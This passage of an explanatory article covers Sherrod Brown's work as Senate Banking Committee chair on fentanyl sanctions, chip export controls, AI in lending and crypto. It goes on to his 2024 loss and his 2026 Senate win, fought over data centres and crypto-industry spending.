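The FEND Off Fentanyl Act requires the president to sanction the main members of fentanyl trafficking groups and gives the Treasury more power against the money laundering that supports them. Its targets include Chinese chemical suppliers. The committee approved it unanimously on 21 June 2023, in what Senator Tillis (2024) described as its first legislative markup (a meeting at which members amend and vote on bills) since 2019. Brown had by then been chair for more than two years. After House leaders removed the bill from the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress passed it in April 2024 as part of a national security package. Brown claimed it as his own in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown's Bill to Crack Down on Fentanyl Traffickers Becomes Law* (2024). Tim Scott of South Carolina, by then the ranking member, said in *Sen. Scott's Fentanyl Bill Signed into Law* that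 he had written and introduced it.

### Leaks, delays and costs

At a hearing in February 2023, Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked how BIS could stop the flow of American technology to China. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, replied that the United States has no monopoly on what advanced manufacturing needs. Controls on civilian technology therefore work better when foreign products face similar limits. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers, he also recommended aggressive use of the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations. At the January 2024 hearing, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund said officials should use AI and data analysis to track smuggling networks.

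The controls also came slowly. Congress gave BIS its new powers in 2018, but BIS did not impose broad restrictions on AI chips for China until more than four years later. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, then made versions that fell just below the limits and sold them to China legally until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

Scott thought the controls cost American companies too much. At the July 2024 hearing he cited a New York Federal Reserve study's estimate that the chip industry had lost $130 billion in stock-market value. He also warned that China could buy similar equipment from American allies. His complaint conflicts with Hagerty's, since tighter controls would normally reduce American companies' sales further. Brown usually responded by calling for more resources for BIS and cooperation with allies. That would help against smugglers and foreign substitutes, but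 not against Nvidia's redesigned chips, which the rules allowed.

### AI in banks and lending

In his hearings on China, Brown discussed advanced technology mainly as a source of military power and surveillance. He discussed AI's effects on Americans at the hearing "Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services" on 20 September 2023, the committee's first on the subject, according to Orrick's *Senate Banking Committee debates AI in finance* (2023).

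Brown worried about borrowers, savers and workers. He said that lending models too often reproduced past discrimination against Black and Latino Americans, and that bias was hard to remove when even developers could not explain a model's decisions. On Wall Street, he added, "efficiency" usually meant lower wages and fewer jobs. He wanted existing financial rules to apply to AI at a minimum, with new laws to fill any gaps. He said Congress must require "rigorous testing and evaluation" of AI models before anyone used them in the real world. This was his most far-reaching proposal, but he did not say who would run the tests or what a model would have to do to pass.

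Rounds, standing in for Scott as the senior Republican, agreed that lending algorithms could not be black boxes. But he was more worried about regulators acting too soon, and said China had no intention of slowing down. Brown had reason to worry about bias, but he overstated how hard lending models are to explain. One witness, Melissa Koide, said her research group, FinRegLab, had tested tools for explaining these models and found that some reliably identified the factors that mattered most, even in complex models. Some automated methods also produced models with smaller gaps between demographic groups than traditional methods did. Koide stressed that results depended on human oversight, and warned that generative AI could give customers false or discriminatory answers (Senate Banking Committee, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, 2025).

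He also sought to combat fraud that used AI to imitate people's voices. After letters went to six of the largest banks that identified customers by voice, he and three other Democrats urged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to address the risk, according to FindKnowDo's *Senate Banking Committee Chair Brown Urges CFPB to Protect Consumers*.

### Digital assets

As chair, Brown could leave bills without a vote, and he used this power most on digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar). After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, he held a hearing on the losses. He said on television that the government might consider banning cryptocurrency, though he thought a ban would be difficult because the business would move abroad. He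 argued that the industry exposed ordinary people to fraud and helped criminals and sanctioned governments move money, and he did not want a new law to weaken existing investor protections.

Crypto companies, which paid for a large campaign against Brown in 2024, accused him of holding up the clear rules they said they needed, and he did hold up their bills. In May 2024 the House voted 279–136, with 71 Democrats in favour, to divide oversight of digital assets between two federal regulators, but Brown's committee never voted on the bill. That spring he said he was open to a stablecoin bill if it addressed his concerns, but the committee didn't vote on one. After Scott became chair in January 2025, the committee approved a stablecoin bill in March, and Trump signed it in July.

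Brown wasn't the only obstacle. McHenry had tried to attach crypto bills to the 2023 NDAA, and Andy Barr, a senior Republican on his committee, told Bloomberg that he expected both those bills and the outbound investment amendment to be dropped. Waiting also left the people Brown wanted to protect at risk, because throughout his four years as chair, no federal law required stablecoin issuers to keep enough safe assets to repay everyone who held their coins.

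## Defeat in 2024 and return in 2026

Brown lost his seat on 5 November 2024 to Bernie Moreno, a businessman and car dealer from the Cleveland area whom Donald Trump had endorsed. Moreno won 50.1% to 46.5%, a margin of 206,434 votes. Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points the same day, so Brown's losing margin was about 7.6 points smaller than that of his party's presidential ticket.

Republicans attacked Brown over immigration, inflation and transgender athletes, and tied him to President Biden. Brown campaigned on abortion rights, wages and the new fentanyl law. The campaign was the most expensive in Ohio's history, at an estimated $500 million, according to the Ohio law firm Bricker Graydon's *2024 General Election Results and Analysis* (2024).

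About $40 million of that came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them). Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs. As Banking Committee chair, Brown had not brought the industry's bills to a vote. Fairshake took credit for his defeat, according to *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026).

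It is hard to check whether Fairshake deserves credit for Brown's defeat. To change the result on its own, it would have had to persuade about 103,000 people to switch from Brown to Moreno, at roughly $390 each. That is possible, but it is a lot to expect from about 8% of the money in a race where both sides advertised heavily.

### A year out of office

After leaving the Senate in January 2025, Brown took a fellowship at Harvard and founded the Dignity of Work Institute, a nonprofit focused on the problems of American workers. "Dignity of work" had long been his political slogan.

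Brown argued that Democrats had to become the workers' party again. In his view, many workers had stopped trusting the party because its leaders had supported trade agreements such as NAFTA, which President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, got through Congress in 1993. Brown's own defeat complicates this argument, because he had opposed those agreements for three decades and talked about wages constantly. Perhaps the party's reputation outweighed his own, in which case one candidate could not fix the problem alone. Or many of these voters may have cared more about other issues.

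In August 2025, Brown entered the race for Ohio's other Senate seat. JD Vance had won it in 2022 and resigned to become vice president, and Governor Mike DeWine had appointed his lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, to replace Vance. Under Ohio law, an appointee serves only until voters can fill the rest of the term at a regular statewide election, so Husted had to run in 2026 to keep the seat and would have to run again in 2028 for a full term.

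Brown won the Democratic primary in May 2026 with 89% of the vote, and Husted had no primary opponent. By mid-April Brown had raised $24.5 million to Husted's $10.3 million. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats needed a net gain of four for a majority because Vance could break a 50–50 tie. Stevenson described Ohio as a crucial part of the Democrats' path to that majority.

### The dispute over data centres

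The AI industry needs large numbers of data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers, to train and run its models. Ohio has more than 200, the fifth most of any state, according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). Data centres use a lot of land, electricity and cooling water, and employ few people once they are built.

Data centres had barely registered with the candidates in 2025, according to *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026), but by the following summer Brown was campaigning on the issue. In early July he began a television advertisement that called Husted a chief ally of the data centre industry and linked him to projects that critics blamed for higher energy prices, according to *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026). Later that month, *Sherrod Brown aims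 to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported two new advertisements on the same theme.

Brown talked most about electricity. Meta was building a data centre on 280 acres about 20 miles south of Toledo, over the objections of some residents. After visiting the site, Brown told supporters in Toledo that once data centres are built, "your electric rates go up and you have no say in it."

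A large new customer can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. The utility may build power lines and substations to serve it and spread the cost over all its customers, and the extra demand can push up the price of power until new plants open. Brown presented this real risk as a certainty, but whether households pay depends on how regulators divide the costs and how fast supply grows.

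Husted answered with a bill that would require states to set new standards for data centres. The companies would have to pay for their own power generation, and utilities could not pass the cost of new transmission lines on to consumers. Husted thus accepted Brown's main complaint, but his bill would still let the industry keep building. DeWine had already paused new tax exemptions for data centres in May.

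Brown also said Husted was responsible for bringing data centres to Ohio. As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported tax breaks for them, but the incentives were the policy of DeWine's whole administration, and companies had other reasons to choose the state.

The position was popular. A Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, and Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Some unions were less comfortable with it because data centres provide construction work. The Cleveland building trades council and two locals of the operating engineers endorsed Husted, but the electricians, carpenters, plumbers and the Ohio AFL-CIO backed Brown.

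In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, warned AI companies in a memo that the race was a "dead heat". The committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and said that politicians across the country would avoid such projects if he lost and the industry got the blame. It had private polling, but it also had reason to alarm the companies, so the memo is better evidence of Republican worry than of how people would vote.

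Brown had little power over the industry, even after winning the argument. State and local officials decide most questions about where data centres go, what households pay for electricity and which companies get state tax breaks. A senator can change federal energy law or attach conditions to federal money, but Brown had never sat on the Senate's energy committee.

His attacks also concerned the costs of the buildings, not what companies should have to show before they release an AI model. He had called for mandatory testing of AI models at a Banking Committee hearing in 2023. Brown did not mention AI when supporters asked about his first priorities after the election. He listed the war in Iran, tariffs and corruption, and promised to ban members of Congress from trading stocks.

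### Money from the crypto and AI industries

Fairshake returned to Ohio in 2026. It announced in September that it would spend $30 million against Brown, and by late October the total had passed $55 million. Davis-Diver describes the campaign as revenge for a vote in which Senate Democrats defeated a bill the industry wanted. Brown was out of office when the vote took place, but the industry expected him to have a significant role in regulating digital assets if he returned to the Senate.

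Brown used the spending in his speeches, telling the Toledo audience that the "crypto/data center crowd" was against him because he would take them on. The two industries overlap somewhat, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in both and companies that create new bitcoins run their own data centres. But Fairshake opposed him over crypto, and combining the two let him turn an obscure dispute about financial regulation into one about electricity bills.

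On the other side, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against Husted and Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Even if all of that had gone to Ohio, it would have been less than a twentieth of Fairshake's total. Advertising in the race eventually passed $500 million, according to a *Columbus Dispatch* figure that Stevenson quotes, so Fairshake accounted for roughly a tenth of it.

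### Why Brown won the second time

Brown won on 3 November 2026 by 50.2% to 44.9%, a margin of 250,273 votes. Most of the other votes went to Bill Redpath, a Libertarian, and Greg Levy, a socialist who ran as an independent. Brown was the first person since Slade Gorton of Washington in 1988 to win a Senate election after losing a Senate seat.

Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, certified the statewide results on 4 December, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026). County audits are still under way, and LaRose can amend the totals if they find mistakes. A recount in Lucas County has already found more than 2,500 missing votes, about a hundredth of Brown's lead, and reversed the result of a state House race.

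| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of election | Presidential year | Midterm under a Republican president |
| Republican candidate | Bernie Moreno, challenger | Jon Husted, appointed senator |
| Votes for Brown | 2,650,949 (46.5%) | 2,354,302 (50.2%) |
| Votes for the Republican | 2,857,383 (50.1%) | 2,104,029 (44.9%) |
| Turnout of registered voters | 71.7% | 59.2% |
| Other results in Ohio | Trump won by 11.2 points | Democrats won every statewide office except auditor |
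| Fairshake's spending | $40 million | More than $55 million |

Brown won in 2026 with almost 300,000 fewer votes than he received when he lost in 2024. Turnout is lower in midterms, and the Republican vote fell by much more, about 753,000. Some Moreno voters must have stayed home and others may have switched to Brown, but the totals do not show how many did each.

Fairshake spent more in 2026 than in 2024, and Brown won, but its advertisements may still have hurt him both times. If they shifted the margin two points against him in each election, then without them he would have lost by about 1.6 points in 2024 and won by about 7.3 in 2026, so the winners would have been the same. Groups like Fairshake also choose races they expect to be close, and their opponents raise money in response, which makes it even harder to infer the effect of the spending from who won.

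The same problem arises with data centres. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026) wrote in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* that the issue "played heavily" in the campaign, along with the cost of living. But Brown took up data centres in a year when voters were also unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war in Iran. David Niven, the Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity.

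The other results support Niven. Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Ohio, and Brown's was one of eight Senate seats they took from Republicans in states Trump had carried in 2024. A swing that wide must have had a cause beyond one Senate race, although data centres could have added to it. To measure the effect of data centres, researchers would have to compare towns near proposed sites with similar towns elsewhere, or interview the same voters before and after they heard Brown's argument. They could measure Fairshake's effect by comparing television markets where it advertised heavily with markets where it did not.

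Politicians' beliefs about the causes may matter more than the causes themselves. After Brown's defeat in 2024, other members of Congress could conclude that opposing the crypto industry was dangerous. His victory in 2026 gives them less reason to think so. It may also encourage candidates elsewhere to campaign against data centres, as the Republican memo predicted.

### The new term

Brown will take office on 15 December if the Senate is in session then, and otherwise on 3 January 2027. Before he can be sworn in, the governor and the secretary of state must sign his credentials. They could in principle have done so soon after certification, but LaRose's spokesman said that state law requires Husted to finish his term, according to the Marietta Times. An early start would reduce the Republican majority from 53 seats to 52 for the last days of the session and give Brown slightly more seniority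 than the Democrats who first join in January.

Brown is serving the rest of Vance's term, which ends on 3 January 2029. A spokesperson confirmed in late November that he will run for a full term in 2028 (Payne, 2026, *U.S. Sen.-elect Sherrod Brown says he’ll seek reelection in 2028*). That will be a presidential election year, like 2024, and Brown has won a Senate race in only one such year, 2012. Moreno, the new chairman of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, will also have a part in the campaign.

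### The contest for the Agriculture Committee

Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Brown wants to chair the Agriculture Committee. The post is open because Amy Klobuchar, the panel's senior Democrat, is leaving to become governor of Minnesota. Brown has been asking senators and farm lobbyists for support. His rival, Michael Bennet of Colorado, has been outlining policy priorities and discussing whom to hire, according to KXEL. National Journal's *Rural voters' disaffection with Trump could mean big changes* (2026) reported that farm leaders could picture Bennet in the job as early as September.

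Bennet has the advantage, because Brown lost his seniority when he left the Senate and would need an exception to get it back. Brown can argue that he knows the committee well and that a Democrat who must defend a seat in Ohio in two years needs a prominent job. But an exception for Brown would pass over a colleague who has waited his turn, and other senators might worry about being passed over too.

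The crypto industry has a large stake in the outcome because it wants the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to regulate much of the crypto market. The Agriculture Committee oversees that agency, since futures trading began with crops such as grain. The Banking Committee oversees the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a bill to divide crypto oversight between the two agencies would normally need work from both committees. As chair of Agriculture, Brown could delay or rewrite half of it. Fairshake would then have to negotiate with him after spending more than $95 million over two elections. National Journal's *Memo to freshman members* (2026) also predicts that the agriculture committees will have a big role in overseeing data centres and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

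Chairing the Agriculture Committee would give him much less influence over technology exports to China, because the committee has no authority over export controls or CFIUS. Its closest link to his earlier work is foreign ownership of farmland, since the Agriculture Department collects reports on those purchases.

Chuck Schumer, who defeated Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to remain the Democrats' leader, announced his leadership team on 3 December. During that contest, Brown had praised Schumer's experience but also spoken warmly of Van Hollen. Elizabeth Warren will chair the party's Steering Committee, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). She will therefore have a say in whether Brown rejoins her on Banking.

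It is not yet clear whether Brown will return to Banking or Finance. When supporters asked in November which committees he hoped to join, he named only Agriculture. On Banking he would be an ordinary member, ranked below Warren and other Democrats who served under him when he was chair.
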